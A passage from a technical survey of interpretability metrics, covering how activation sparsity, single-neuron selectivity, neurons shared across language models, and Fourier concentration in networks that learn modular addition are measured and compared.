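A common alternative is to count a neuron as inactive when its activation is below a threshold τ. *Late-Stage Generalization Collapse in Grokking* (2026) uses this definition for networks that show grokking, and averages over all inputs and neurons. The result depends on τ. For τ between 0 and 1, the cosine neuron is active on about arccos(τ)/π of inputs, which is 50% for τ = 0, 33% for τ = 0.5 and 14% for τ = 0.9.

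With a fixed threshold, the measured active share also depends on the arbitrary scale of the weights. Multiplying a ReLU neuron's incoming weights and bias by 10 and dividing its outgoing weights by 10 leaves the network's output unchanged, but for the cosine neuron and a threshold of 0.5, it raises the active share from 33% to 48%. In gated models, a signed threshold also counts large negative activations as inactive. Taking absolute values fixes this, but Luo, Song and colleagues (2024), in *Sparsing Law*, point out that it is hard to choose one threshold for all layers.

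They prefer a method that measures how much a neuron contributes to the layer's output:

1. Multiply each neuron's activation by its outgoing weights. This gives a vector nᵢ, and the sum of these vectors is the layer's output.
2. Drop every neuron for which the length of nᵢ is below a cut-off ε.
3. Divide the length of the sum of the dropped vectors by the length of the full output. This is the relative error.
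4. Adjust ε separately in each layer until all layers have the same error, then raise that error until the model's perplexity on held-out text is 1% worse. (Perplexity is the exponential of the average prediction loss.)

Rescaling a ReLU neuron leaves nᵢ unchanged, so this count does not depend on the scale. In a ReLU model with 0.8 billion parameters, it gave an active share 61% lower than counting non-zero activations did. If 20 of every 100 neurons had non-zero activations, for instance, only about 8 would count as active. Many non-zero activations therefore have little effect, and treating only exact zeros as inactive is a choice, as is the 1% tolerance. Average scores on reading-comprehension tests fell by 0.3 percentage points at a tolerance of 1% and by 3.6 at 10%.

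Szatkowski, Będkowski and colleagues (2025), in *Universal Properties of Activation Sparsity in Modern Large Language Models*, set the threshold by the model's accuracy on tests. In each activation vector, they keep the largest entries by magnitude until these make up a chosen share of the sum of magnitudes, and set the rest to zero. Their critical sparsity is the highest share of zeros at which the model keeps at least 99% of its original accuracy.

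### Where in the model to count

In Gemma 3 27B, the same rule applied to the same layers gives a critical sparsity of 74% for the neurons' activations aᵢ, 53% for the gate values σ(gᵢ), 51% for the layer's input and 42% for uᵢ. A figure for "activation sparsity" is therefore hard to interpret unless the paper states which vector it refers to.

An average over a whole model can differ even more from the figure for its neurons. *Event-Driven Language Models with Sparse Neural Activity for Neuromorphic Hardware* (2026) reports that with ReLU in place of SiLU in the language model MMFreeLM, 87.6% of values were zero at one point in the layer, but only about 24% were zero on average over the model. In the unmodified model, rounding to 8-bit numbers had already made about 10% of values zero.

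The denominator is also ambiguous in mixture-of-experts models, which replace each MLP with many smaller ones, called experts, and use a router to select a few of them for each token. Qwen3-30B-A3B uses 8 of 128 experts per token, so 93.75% of the experts' neurons are idle through routing alone. Researchers who study sparsity inside the experts count only the neurons in the selected ones. By that count, *Uncovering Intra-expert Activation Sparsity for Efficient Mixture-of-Expert Model Execution* (2026) reports that fewer than 2% of the neurons are enough to maintain performance in two large Qwen3.5 models. Those models also have a shared expert that processes every token, and the 2% figure applies only if all of its neurons stay on.

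### Which inputs to count over

The cosine neuron's scores are exact because a researcher can run every possible input. Sparse parity with 40 entries has about a trillion possible inputs, but its designer knows the probability of each pattern, so the ideal score is still exact. Text has no complete list of inputs and no single correct distribution, so any score for a neuron applies only to the sample used to measure it.

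A detector's score depends on how common its feature is in that sample. Voita and colleagues found one neuron in OPT-66B that detects forms of "he" and "him", and another that detects "weather". The pronoun neuron will be active far more often in ordinary prose, but the weather neuron could be active more often in a collection of forecasts. An ideal on-off detector has a kurtosis of 998 in text where its word makes up 1 in 1,000 tokens and 98 in text where it makes up 1 in 100, although the neuron is unchanged.

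Small samples make kurtosis estimates noisy. In 10,000 tokens, a word that makes up 1 in 1,000 tokens appears about 10 times, but 5 or 15 appearances would not be surprising. The estimated kurtosis would be about 1,998 with 5 appearances and 665 with 15.

Sampling also makes it difficult to identify dead neurons, which never become active on any input. Voita and colleagues found that in some layers of OPT-66B, more than 70% of neurons stayed inactive on over 20 million tokens. They note that these neurons might respond to patterns too rare to appear in their data. If the tokens were independent draws, a neuron that stayed inactive on 20 million of them would have a true activation rate below about 1 in 7 million, with 95% confidence. Neighbouring tokens are not independent, so the actual upper limit is higher. In modular addition, all 12,769 possible inputs can be tested, so a neuron that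 is zero on every one is certainly dead.

Activity also varies from token to token. In *Sparser, Faster, Lighter Transformer Language Models*, Cetin, Peluchetti and colleagues (2026) counted active neurons in a 1.5-billion-parameter model they had trained with a mild penalty on activation size. Counts were lowest for pieces of web addresses and words such as "doesn", and among the highest for "Vermont" and "formaldehyde". They were also much higher for the first few tokens of a text. According to Luo and colleagues, *ProSparse* (2024) had already shown that models tend to be sparser on code and multiple-choice questions.

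### Measured figures in language models

Li and colleagues measured activation sparsity in T5-Base, and their results made it a widely studied topic. At the start of training, about half of the model's activations were non-zero, because random weights give positive and negative values about equally often. By the end, an average of about 3% were non-zero, with individual layers ranging from 1.1% to 12.0%.

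Smooth activation functions have since become the norm, so some researchers have converted models that use them to ReLU. *ProSparse* did this with Llama 2 7B, then trained the model further with a penalty that encourages zeros. This brought the share of zeros to 89.3% with comparable performance.

ReLU is also back in use in squared form. In *BitSparse*, Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2026) counted the activations that were exactly zero in Nemotron-H-8B, which uses squared ReLU. The share averaged 92.7% over 256 batches of text, and the lowest batch had 91.8%. In a model with 162 million parameters, the share rose from about 50% to 82% during training.

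| Model | Activation function | What counts as inactive | Share inactive | Measured by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| T5-Base | ReLU | Exact zero | About 97% | Li and colleagues |
| Nemotron-H-8B | Squared ReLU | Exact zero | 92.7% | Zhu and colleagues |
| 1.5-billion-parameter model | Gated, with ReLU | Exact zero | 84% | Cetin and colleagues |
| The same design, trained with a penalty | Gated, with ReLU | Exact zero | Over 99% | Cetin and colleagues |
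| Gemma 3 27B | Gated, smooth | Removable at 99% of accuracy | 74% | Szatkowski and colleagues |
| Qwen2.5-32B | Gated, smooth | Removable at 99% of accuracy | 66% | Szatkowski and colleagues |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Gated, smooth | Removable at 99% of accuracy | 52% | Szatkowski and colleagues |

The last three rows are not comparable with the first four, because an exact zero can be read directly from an activation, whereas a critical sparsity depends on the test and on how much damage the researcher tolerates. For LLaDA-8B, a language model that fills in a whole text over several steps, Szatkowski and colleagues found critical sparsities from 51% on one benchmark to 83% on another. Further training also matters. The instruction-tuned version of Gemma 3 27B reaches 84%, compared with 74% for the base model.

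The smooth models are probably less sparse than the ReLU models even when the same rule is applied to both. Luo and colleagues trained pairs of models with 0.1 to 1.2 billion parameters that differed in their activation function, and applied their 1% perplexity rule to each. The ReLU models were always sparser and performed similarly on tests. With more training data, the share of active neurons fell in the ReLU models and rose in the SiLU models.

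The evidence on how model size affects sparsity is mixed. Li and colleagues found that a smaller percentage of neurons was active in larger T5 models, though the number of active neurons rose with layer width. Critical sparsity rises steadily with size across the four Gemma 3 models, from 50% to 74%, but in the Qwen2.5 family it falls from 71% at 3 billion parameters to 61% at 7 billion. Luo and colleagues estimated the level that sparsity would approach with unlimited training data and found that it hardly depended on model size.

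### Sparse activations without specialisation

Li and colleagues also tested whether sparse activations come from structure in the data. They trained an image model on ImageNet-21k with random labels, and on average fewer than 10% of the neurons in each layer were active. Activations were also sparse when they trained on an endless supply of random images with random labels, in which no pair repeated. This data contained nothing to learn and no concept for a neuron to specialise in, so they suspect that the training process itself pushes activations down.

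Designers can also set the level of activity directly. The *Spark Transformer* (2025) keeps about 8% of its neurons active by design, and the share is already close to 8% before training begins. When Cetin and colleagues added the penalty on activation size to their models, the average number of active neurons per layer fell from 911 of 5,632 to fewer than 30. Average test accuracy was almost unchanged, at 46.4% without the penalty and 46.2% with it. The penalty favours small activations regardless of what a neuron responds to, so the drop in activity is not evidence of a proportional gain in specialisation.

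*Tracing the Path to Grokking* (2025) reports that in small networks, the share of inactive ReLU neurons falls while the network memorises its training data and rises again later, and proposes using the rise to predict grokking. This may work for a given task, but the final level of activity is a poor guide to the solution the network has learned. In modular addition, for example, ideal cosine neurons are active on half of all inputs, about the same share as neurons in a network with random weights.

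## How selectively single neurons respond

To measure how selective a neuron is, researchers compare its activity with labels on the inputs, written explanations of the neuron, or the neurons of another model. They need this comparison because how often a neuron is active does not show what it responds to. Some researchers instead measure how a neuron affects the model's output.

### Predicting a labelled property

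The simplest approach treats a neuron as a detector. Researchers label each input for a property, such as being in French, and choose a threshold for the neuron's activation. Precision is the share of inputs above the threshold that have the property. Recall is the share of inputs with the property that are above the threshold. The F1 score combines the two:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

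It is 1 only if the neuron makes no mistakes.

*Investigating the Encoding of Words in BERT's Neurons using Feature Textualization* (2023) describes two ways to test whether a neuron responds to a concept. One compares the neuron's on-off pattern with the presence of the concept, and the other uses the neuron's activation value to predict the concept. In *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (2023), Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues used sparse probing, which trains a classifier that can read only a few neurons. When the limit is one, this finds the neuron that best predicts the label. They studied how monosemantic "context neurons" are, such as those for French text, and collected examples of polysemantic neurons in early layers.

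In *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale*, Dravid, Bahri and colleagues (2026) tested two neurons from the same layer of the language model Pythia-6.9B as detectors of JavaScript. Only one had a close counterpart in another language model. The test data were functions in six programming languages, with JavaScript making up about 6% of the tokens. For each neuron, they ranked the functions by mean activation and selected from the top until the selection had as many tokens as all the JavaScript functions combined. They then trained GPT-2 further on each selection and measured its perplexity on new JavaScript code.

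| Functions selected by | F1 | Perplexity after training |
|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 0.06 | 3.59 |
| Neuron without a counterpart | 0.09 | 3.23 |
| Neuron with a counterpart | 0.98 | 3.02 |
| The true labels | 1.00 | 3.01 |

Before this experiment, a language model had described both neurons as related to JavaScript, based on their 20 strongest activations in a different dataset. The description was accurate for one neuron and badly incomplete for the other, which also responded to other web code, such as PHP. The experiment covered only one neuron of each type, so it cannot show how common such failures are.

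An F1 score also depends on how common the property is. Suppose a neuron is above its threshold on 90% of JavaScript functions and on 2% of all others. Its F1 is 0.94 if half of the functions are JavaScript, 0.81 if 6% are, and 0.46 if 1% are. A label also tests only one property on one kind of data, so a test set of only code would not reveal whether the JavaScript neuron responds to something unrelated in ordinary prose.

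The number of meanings a neuron has also depends on how finely researchers divide the labels. Dravid and colleagues give the example of a neuron that responds to both cats and dogs. It has one meaning if the label is "mammal", but two if each species has its own label.

### Written explanations

Labels cover only the properties that researchers thought of in advance. Researchers can also show a language model the inputs that activate a neuron most strongly and ask it to explain what the neuron responds to. They can then score the explanation by having a model use it to predict the neuron's activity on new inputs. Dravid and colleagues cite *Language models can explain neurons in language models* (Bills, Cammarata and colleagues, 2023) for the observation that most neurons in large models are not easy to interpret.

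They ran a similar test on an image model, OpenCLIP ViT-B/16. For each of 100 randomly chosen neurons, GPT-5.4 was given the 20 images that activated the neuron most strongly, with maps of where in each image the neuron was active. It then had to pick out the activating images from ten new ones. Five of these were the next strongest for that neuron, and five came from the half of the images with the weakest activations. Across five random samples of 100 neurons, GPT-5.4 classified 79% of the images correctly, compared with 50% for random guessing.

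This is well above chance, but the test contains no moderately activating images, so a neuron can pass even if the explanation fails for most of its activation range. A low score is also hard to interpret, because either the neuron has no single meaning or the explaining model missed it. *Investigating the Encoding of Words in BERT's Neurons using Feature Textualization* objects that such methods replace one black box with another, since the interpretation depends on a second model's predictions.

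The number of examples also affects how many neurons are classed as monosemantic. Dravid and colleagues used GPT-5.4 to assess whether a single visual feature explained the images that most strongly activated a neuron, and varied the number of images from 2 to 50. With more images, the model classed fewer neurons as monosemantic.

### One neuron, several apparent meanings

Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021), in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, showed that the sentences that most activate a neuron can suggest different meanings in different datasets. They examined the 768 coordinates of the vector that represents a sentence in the last layer of BERT, an early language model. In questions from Quora, the sentences that most activated coordinate 221 asked about the meaning of songs. In Wikipedia passages, the top sentences described dated historical events, and in novels they described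 people taking things out of pockets and bags.

Two annotators looked for patterns in sets of ten sentences. Both found a pattern in 80% of the sets that most activated a coordinate, 82% of the sets that most activated a random direction, and 14% of the sets drawn at random. Across four datasets, each coordinate had on average 2.5 distinct patterns.

Bolukbasi and colleagues attribute the illusion partly to the datasets, which occupy separate regions of BERT's activation space. Within a region, sentences with similar meanings lie close together, so the ten furthest in any direction are likely to have something in common. Some patterns carried over between datasets. In any one dataset, 23% to 30% of coordinate-word pairs showed a steady rise or fall in the word's frequency as the activation rose. In the novels and the Wikipedia passages together, only 7.4% of pairs did.

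These coordinates are not neurons in the strict sense, so there was less reason to expect them to be more meaningful than random directions. MLP neurons may be more meaningful. *Interpreting Context Look-ups in Transformers* (2024) argues that the illusion is less likely for neurons that consistently promote one particular next token. In that study, each neuron's strongest examples came from at least two of the smaller datasets that make up the Pile, a large and varied text collection. According to the paper, the illusion could still occur for a neuron that reaches its maximum in only one type of text.

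A hand calculation for modular addition, where the neuron's meaning is known, shows the same effect. After the ReLU, an idealised cosine neuron with frequency 14 is most active when the inputs sum to 0 modulo 113, as 113 of the 12,769 input pairs do. The 20 inputs that activate it most therefore all sum to 0, and an annotator would conclude that the neuron detects a sum of zero. If the dataset had no pairs that sum to 0, the strongest inputs would sum to 8 or 105 instead.

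Over all pairs, the correlation between "the sum is 0" and the neuron's activation is only 0.17. The F1 score for this label falls from 1 at a threshold of 0.999 to 0.03 at a threshold of 0. The neuron's only feature is its frequency, which an explanation based on its strongest activations does not include.

### Neurons that recur in other models

Comparing models avoids the need for labels. If two separately trained models have neurons that are active on the same inputs, those neurons probably reflect something in the data. Gurnee and colleagues used this approach to find universal neurons. They counted a neuron as universal if its average best correlation exceeded the randomly rotated baseline by more than 0.5, though they note that this threshold is arbitrary. Just over 1% of neurons met this criterion in GPT-2 medium and in Pythia-160M, and 4.16% did in GPT-2 small. Examples include neurons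 that respond to a particular letter, to a preceding comma, or to medical text.

Their copies of GPT-2 had the same architecture and training data, whereas Dravid and colleagues compared models from the Pythia, GPT-2, OPT and Qwen2.5 families. These models had about 100 million to 30 billion parameters and about 40,000 to 2 million neurons.

1. They ran about 10 million tokens from the Pile through two models of similar size.
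2. The models split text into tokens differently, so they averaged activations over stretches of text whose boundaries both models share.
3. They computed the Pearson correlation between every neuron in one model and every neuron in the other.
4. They kept a pair only if each neuron was the other's best match, which makes the two neurons mutual nearest neighbours.

They call the neurons that pass "Rosetta neurons"; "shared neurons" will do here. The number of shared neurons R grew with the number of neurons N as

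R = cN^α,

with α between about 0.5 and 0.7, depending on the families compared. Because α is below 1, shared neurons become more numerous but make up a smaller share of the total. At α = 0.6, a model with ten times as many neurons has about four times as many shared ones. Over the whole range from 40,000 to 2 million neurons, these exponents imply that the share falls to between 14% and 31% of its initial value. Image models gave exponents in the same range.

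Larger models have more candidates for matching, which could by itself produce this growth. To check, Dravid and colleagues ran the procedure on untrained networks with random weights and found few matches and no consistent trend with size. They also ran it on trained models after shuffling the text positions for one of them, so that the correlations compared activations on unrelated inputs. This left only 20 to 100 pairs, again with no trend. Allowing more than one nearest neighbour raised the counts but hardly changed the exponents.

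These controls make it unlikely that the matching procedure alone creates the growth. The exponents are less certain because each language-model curve is based on only three to six combinations of models. The pattern may also depend on how a model was trained. The image model DINOv3, whose training constrains its intermediate layers, showed no clear trend, although its predecessor DINOv2 did.

### Why the shared fraction might shrink

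Dravid and colleagues explain the exponent with a model of how a network divides its neurons among features. They assume that there are more features than neurons and that the importance of the r-th most important feature is proportional to r^(−β), with β above 1. Each feature's isolation score, s_r, is the variance that the feature contributes to its most dedicated neuron, divided by the variance of everything else in that neuron.

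The network then chooses the scores to maximise

Σ r^(−β) log(1 + s_r), subject to Σ s_r ≤ κN,

where κ is a constant. The logarithm means that cleaning up a feature brings less and less benefit, and the limit means that isolation is scarce. At the optimum, an extra unit of isolation must be worth the same for every feature that receives any. That benefit is r^(−β)/(1 + s_r), so 1 + s_r must be proportional to r^(−β), which gives

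s_r = (r₀/r)^β − 1 for r < r₀,

and 0 for all less important features. Adding up these scores gives a total roughly proportional to r₀^β. The total must equal κN, so the cut-off r₀ grows as N^(1/β).

If two neurons in different models are dedicated to the same feature, each has isolation score s, and the rest of their activity is unrelated, their correlation is s/(1 + s), which is 0.5 at s = 1. Only features with a high enough s therefore produce reliable matches between models, and the number of these features also grows as N^(1/β). The measured exponents of 0.5 to 0.7 correspond to β between about 1.4 and 2.

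Any exponent between 0 and 1 would fit some value of β, so the counts alone are a weak test of this model. Dravid and colleagues also ran simulations that recovered the predicted exponents, but they built the predicted isolation scores into the simulated neurons. The simulations therefore test whether matching finds isolated features, but not whether trained networks allocate features this way.

### Are shared neurons more selective?

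The model also predicts that, as networks grow, shared neurons should respond more selectively while the rest still respond to a mix of features. This prediction is easier to test, and Dravid and colleagues did so in language models. They took the cosine similarity between each neuron's outgoing weights and the vector that the language model uses to score each word in its vocabulary. For each neuron, they then computed the excess kurtosis of these similarities (kurtosis minus 3), which is high if the neuron strongly affects only a few words. The average excess kurtosis rose with model size for shared neurons in Pythia, OPT and Qwen2.5, and stayed near zero for the other neurons.

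This result supports the prediction, but it measures how selective neurons are in the words they promote rather than in the inputs that activate them. A neuron that responds only to legal documents might raise the probability of many different words and so score low. A few extreme neurons can also skew the average kurtosis. In image models, the proportion of shared neurons that GPT-5.4 judged monosemantic rose with model size, while the proportion among other neurons fell. This agrees with the language results, although the measure is different.

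To measure specialisation by subject, they took the 20 passages that most activated each shared neuron and sorted them by source. For each type of text, they calculated

share of top passages of that type / share of all tokens of that type.

A value of 1 means the type is as common among the top passages as in the data. Mathematics makes up 3.17% of the tokens, for example, so a value of 2 would mean 6.34% of the top passages are mathematical. In larger Pythia models, values were higher for code and mathematics and lower for general prose and conversation. Random samples of 1,000 non-shared neurons showed no comparable shift. All the Pythia models trained on the same data, so the larger ones had not seen more code.

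This score describes the whole group of shared neurons. The score for code is the same whether half of the neurons have only code among their top passages and the other half have none, or every neuron has code in half of its top passages. The neurons are specialised in the first case and mixed in the second. The JavaScript experiment shows that at least one shared neuron is highly specialised, but the group score can't show how many others are.

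### Neurons defined by their effect

Researchers can also identify a neuron by what changes when they interfere with it. Liu, Wang and Li (2025), in *Distributed Specialization*, looked for neurons that help GPT-2 and Pythia models predict rare tokens. They fixed each neuron in the last MLP layer at its mean activation and measured

Δloss(i) = average of |loss with neuron i intact − loss with neuron i fixed|

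on rare tokens. They defined these as tokens below the 15th percentile of frequency, after excluding the very rarest.

When they ranked the neurons by this score, about 1% formed a plateau of unusually high influence. Influence then declined as a power law before dropping quickly for the remaining neurons. The same analysis on common tokens showed no plateau. An earlier study, *Emergent Specialization* (Liu, Wang and Li, 2025), found that the plateau contained 1.7% of the neurons in the last MLP layer of Pythia-410M and developed gradually during training.

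This score does not show that the neurons respond to rare tokens or affect only those tokens. Neurons are ranked separately for rare and common tokens, so the same neuron could be near the top of both rankings. Gurnee and colleagues found neurons in GPT-2 that make the model's predictions more or less certain overall. Such a neuron could have a large effect on rare tokens without being specialised for them.

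The evidence that rare-token neurons work together is also mixed. In the earlier study, Liu and colleagues report an average cosine similarity of about 0.41 between the activations of rare-token neurons, compared with 0.03 for random ones. But the average correlations were only 0.004 to 0.052 across five models. In GPT-2 Large, neurons that boost rare tokens had an average correlation of 0.004, lower than the 0.012 for random neurons. The two measures may differ because cosine similarity, unlike correlation, does not subtract each neuron's mean, so two neurons that are usually active can look similar even if the changes in their activations are unrelated.

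In *Distributed Specialization*, Liu and colleagues conclude that these neurons do not form clusters, because their clustering score was significantly higher than that of random neurons in only one of five models. However, the score was higher in all five (0.27 to 0.39, compared with 0.15 to 0.19 for random neurons), so the lack of significance in the other four is weak evidence against clustering.

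Other neurons have more specific effects. Gurnee and colleagues found one that lowers the probability of all numbers between 1700 and 2050, which are mostly years, and others that can effectively switch off an attention head, which moves information between positions in the text. *Interpreting Context Look-ups in Transformers* links attention heads to neurons that promote a particular next token. Disabling the linked head lowered that token's probability more on text where the head had been active. In all these cases, researchers can describe the neuron's effect precisely without knowing everything that activates it.

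### Matching two networks that add

Gurnee and colleagues distinguish between networks that compute the same function, networks that use the same algorithm, and networks whose individual neurons match. For example, two networks can compute modular addition with the same algorithm even though their neurons do not match. The argument below is a calculation on idealised neurons, not an experiment.

Suppose a neuron in one network computes cos(2πkn/113) before the ReLU, and a neuron in the other computes cos(2πln/113), where k and l are different frequencies between 1 and 56. Their product is

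½ cos(2π(k − l)n/113) + ½ cos(2π(k + l)n/113).

Each term averages to zero over all values of n, because neither k − l nor k + l is a multiple of 113. Each neuron also has a mean of zero, so the correlation between the two is exactly 0. If the two networks share no frequencies, no neuron in one correlates with any neuron in the other, even if both networks consist entirely of specialised neurons.

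The ReLU weakens this result slightly, because it adds multiples of the original frequency to each neuron's activity. If l is twice k, the correlation after the ReLU can reach about 0.33. For other pairs of different frequencies it is close to zero. No neurons would therefore count as universal under Gurnee and colleagues' threshold of 0.5. The mutual-nearest-neighbour rule would still return at least one pair, because it has no minimum correlation and the two neurons with the highest correlation are always each other's nearest neighbour. If the small correlations left in real networks behaved like independent noise, the rule would pair up about half of the neurons. Anyone applying it to small networks would need to add a minimum correlation.

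Networks do choose different frequencies in practice. Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, trained networks on modular addition and related tasks, such as combining permutations. For addition modulo 113, four random seeds gave these frequencies:

| Seed | Main frequencies |
|---|---|
| 1 | 16, 30, 56 |
| 2 | 43, 49, 52, 53 |
| 3 | 19, 25, 33, 56 |
| 4 | 11, 12, 18 |

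Of the six pairs of networks, only seeds 1 and 3 have a frequency in common. This is roughly what chance would produce, since two networks that each picked four of the 56 frequencies at random would have none in common 74% of the time. Chughtai and colleagues found that networks consistently used the same general algorithm but varied in how many components they learned and in what order. They call this weak universality, in contrast to strong universality, where all networks would learn the same features and circuits.

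The choice of frequency is arbitrary because addition has a symmetry. Multiplying every number by the same non-zero factor modulo 113 preserves addition but turns one frequency into another, so all 56 frequencies suit the task equally well. Someone who knows the algorithm can use this symmetry to compare the networks. They can match a neuron with frequency k to one with frequency l by finding a factor m such that lm equals k modulo 113, then multiplying the second network's inputs by m. The two idealised neurons are then identical except for a possible phase shift.

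In text, some words and topics are much more common than others, which could lead separately trained models to dedicate neurons to the same features. Dravid and colleagues build this into their model by assuming that features have the same order of importance in every network. In modular addition, every frequency is equally useful, so there is no such order, and finding few neurons shared between networks would not mean that the neurons lack selectivity.

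Matching neurons across networks could still work on other algorithmic tasks, such as sparse parity, where the task fixes which three entries matter. If two networks each have one neuron for each of the eight patterns of those entries, as Merrill and colleagues suspect of their eight-neuron networks, every neuron has a perfect match in the other network. Their six-neuron networks have too few neurons to cover every pattern this way, so they would match an eight-neuron network only partly, if at all.

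## Fourier concentration in networks that add numbers

Small algorithmic networks and language models can both add, so addition allows the closest comparison between them. In a small network that adds modulo a prime p, the features are waves, and researchers can measure how strongly the weights concentrate on a few frequencies. Language models also show wave-like components when they add, but they do ordinary rather than modular addition and learned about numbers from text.

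### How a small network adds modulo p

Nanda and colleagues worked out the algorithm from the weights of their trained transformer. Let the frequency k be a whole number, and let ω = 2πk/p. For inputs a and b, the network scores each candidate answer c as follows.

1. The embedding turns a into cos(ωa) and sin(ωa), and b into cos(ωb) and sin(ωb).
2. The attention and MLP layers combine these into waves in the sum of the inputs: cos(ω(a + b)) = cos(ωa)cos(ωb) − sin(ωa)sin(ωb), and sin(ω(a + b)) = sin(ωa)cos(ωb) + cos(ωa)sin(ωb).
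3. The output weights turn these into cos(ω(a + b − c)) = cos(ω(a + b))cos(ωc) + sin(ω(a + b))sin(ωc).
4. The network adds up the values of cos(ω(a + b − c)) for all its frequencies, and the total is the score of c.

Every wave in the total peaks at 1 when c is the right answer, so a single frequency would be enough in principle, but the margin would be tiny. With k = 14 and p = 113, the right answer scores 1 and the best wrong answer 0.998. The network uses five frequencies (14, 35, 41, 42 and 52). If they have equal weight, the right answer scores 5 and the best wrong answer about 2.6, because no wrong answer is near the peak of every wave at once.

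Nanda and colleagues fitted this formula to the network's output scores and found that it explained 95% of the variance. Replacing the scores with the formula's values lowered the test loss from 2.4 × 10⁻⁷ to 4.7 × 10⁻⁸.

Step 2 multiplies waves, which a ReLU neuron cannot do directly. He and colleagues explain how a group of neurons can do it in a network with one hidden layer. They found that a neuron's weight for input number j is proportional to cos(ωj + φ), and its weight towards answer c is proportional to cos(ωc + 2φ). The phase φ differs between neurons. If the activation function were squaring, the neuron would add to the score of c an amount proportional to

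cos²(ω(a − b)/2) × [cos(ω(a + b − c)) + 2cos(ωc + 2φ) + cos(ω(a + b + c) + 4φ)].

The first term in the square brackets is the wave the network needs. The other two depend on φ, so they cancel if the neurons of each frequency have evenly spread phases. The factor in front of the brackets depends on the difference between the inputs. He et al. prove that if all frequencies are equally represented, this factor leaves false peaks at c = 2a and c = 2b, each half as high as the true peak.

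Squaring is a good substitute for ReLU here. Replacing the ReLU in a trained network with squaring or the absolute value left accuracy at 100%. Replacing it with cubing, or using no activation function, reduced accuracy to about 4%, which is chance level for a network with 23 possible answers.

That network adds modulo 23 and has 512 neurons. Each neuron is concentrated on one frequency, but the layer as a whole is not concentrated, because its neurons together cover all 11 possible frequencies. In the network of Nanda and colleagues, most neurons also have a single frequency, but the layer uses only 5 of the 56 possible frequencies. Readers therefore need to know whether a score describes single neurons or a whole layer.

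### Scores for frequencies

A neuron that receives one of p numbers as input has p weights, one for each number. The discrete Fourier transform rewrites these weights as a constant, (p − 1)/2 cosine coefficients and (p − 1)/2 sine coefficients. For p = 113, there are 56 of each.

The usual IPR for such coefficients ν is Σν⁴/(Σν²)². A single wave with phase φ has one cosine coefficient proportional to cos φ and one sine coefficient proportional to sin φ, so

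IPR = cos⁴φ + sin⁴φ = 1 − ½ sin²(2φ).

This is 1/2 if the two parts are equal, 1 if the wave is a pure cosine or a pure sine, and 3/4 on average over evenly spread phases. Some researchers use complex coefficients, which split every wave into two equal halves and give 1/2 for any phase. So a neuron with exactly one frequency can score anywhere from 1/2 to 1. Computing the score from the power at each frequency, which is the sum of the squared cosine and sine coefficients, removes this ambiguity.

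For p = 113 and separate cosine and sine coefficients, some idealised neurons score as follows.

| Weights on the 113 input numbers | IPR |
|---|---|
| One frequency, pure cosine | 1 |
| One frequency, equal cosine and sine parts | 0.5 |
| Two equally strong frequencies, equal cosine and sine parts | 0.25 |
| Random values from a normal distribution | About 0.027 |
| Non-zero for one number only | About 0.013 |

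Other scores describe a whole weight matrix. For each frequency, researchers take the length of the vector formed by its coefficients across all neurons or embedding dimensions, then measure how unequal these lengths are. Nanda and colleagues measure this inequality with the Gini coefficient. Another score, the top-five energy share, is the power at the five strongest frequencies divided by the total power.

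Furuta, Minegishi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Empirical Interpretation of Internal Circuits and Properties in Grokked Transformers*, added two more. Let μ_k and ν_k be the cosine and sine coefficients of frequency k across the matrix, and let K be the number of frequencies. Fourier Frequency Density (FFD) is the share of these 2K components that are longer than half the longest component of the same kind:

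FFD = (1/2K) Σ_k ( 1[‖μ_k‖ > ½ max‖μ‖] + 1[‖ν_k‖ > ½ max‖ν‖] ),

where 1[…] is 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. This is a count above a threshold, divided by the width. The Fourier Coefficient Ratio (FCR) compares the cosine and sine parts at each frequency:

FCR = (1/K) Σ_k min(‖μ_k‖/‖ν_k‖, ‖ν_k‖/‖μ_k‖).

It is 1 if the two parts are always equal and close to 0 if one is always much larger than the other. Three idealised layers with 56 frequencies show how the scores differ.

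| Layer | Gini | Top-five share | FFD | FCR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five equally strong frequencies, balanced cosines and sines, faint balanced noise elsewhere | 0.91 | 100% | 0.09 | 1 |
| All 56 frequencies equally strong, balanced | 0 | 9% | 1 | 1 |
| All 56 equally strong, cosine part ten times the sine part | 0 | 9% | 1 | 0.1 |

FCR does not measure concentration, since the first two layers score the same. It also weights every frequency equally, so in the first layer it mostly describes the 51 frequencies that the network does not use.

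### Measured concentration after training

Manir and Rupa (2026), in *A Systematic Empirical Study of Grokking*, trained a transformer and two MLP networks to add modulo 97 and measured the top-five share of their embeddings. Manning-Coe, Gliozzi and colleagues (2025), in *Grokking vs. Learning*, trained a network with one hidden layer to add modulo 113. They could make it either grok or learn steadily without a long delay by changing only the scale of the initial weights.

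In *Grokking Can Be Steered*, Sager, Vilimelis Aceituno and colleagues (2026) trained networks with two hidden layers of 256 neurons to add modulo 31. In some of the networks, they rescaled the gradients of the neurons in the first hidden layer to the same length at each step, a method they call credit equalisation. They measured how much of each neuron's Fourier power lies at its strongest frequency.

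| Network | Score | Value | Measured by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | Top-five share of the embedding | 98.5% | Manir and Rupa |
| MLP with GELU | Top-five share of the embedding | 74.7% | Manir and Rupa |
| MLP with ReLU | Top-five share of the embedding | 75.6% | Manir and Rupa |
| One hidden layer, grokked | Mean IPR per neuron | 0.43 | Manning-Coe and colleagues |
| One hidden layer, steady learning | Mean IPR per neuron | 0.53 | Manning-Coe and colleagues |
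| Two hidden layers, ordinary training | Mean power share at a neuron's strongest frequency | 0.667 | Sager and colleagues |
| Two hidden layers, credit equalisation | Mean power share at a neuron's strongest frequency | 0.884 | Sager and colleagues |

Manir and Rupa suggest that attention makes the transformer's spectrum sparser. Their experiment cannot show this, because they trained the transformer and the MLPs with different optimisers and weight decay, and the shares come from one random seed per model. The transformer's top five frequencies also include frequency 0, the constant part of the embedding, which is the same for every number and so cannot distinguish one number from another.

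The cut-off at five is arbitrary too. A network that used eight frequencies equally would have a top-five share of 62.5%, even though all its energy would be in useful waves. All three networks reached at least 99% test accuracy, so a share of 75% does not mean that a quarter of the embedding is noise.

Manning-Coe and colleagues interpret their two IPR values as evidence that grokking and steady learning produce the same features, because both values are close to the 1/2 expected when each neuron uses one frequency. A mean of 0.53 is above 1/2, so some neurons must have unequal cosine and sine parts or a large constant part.

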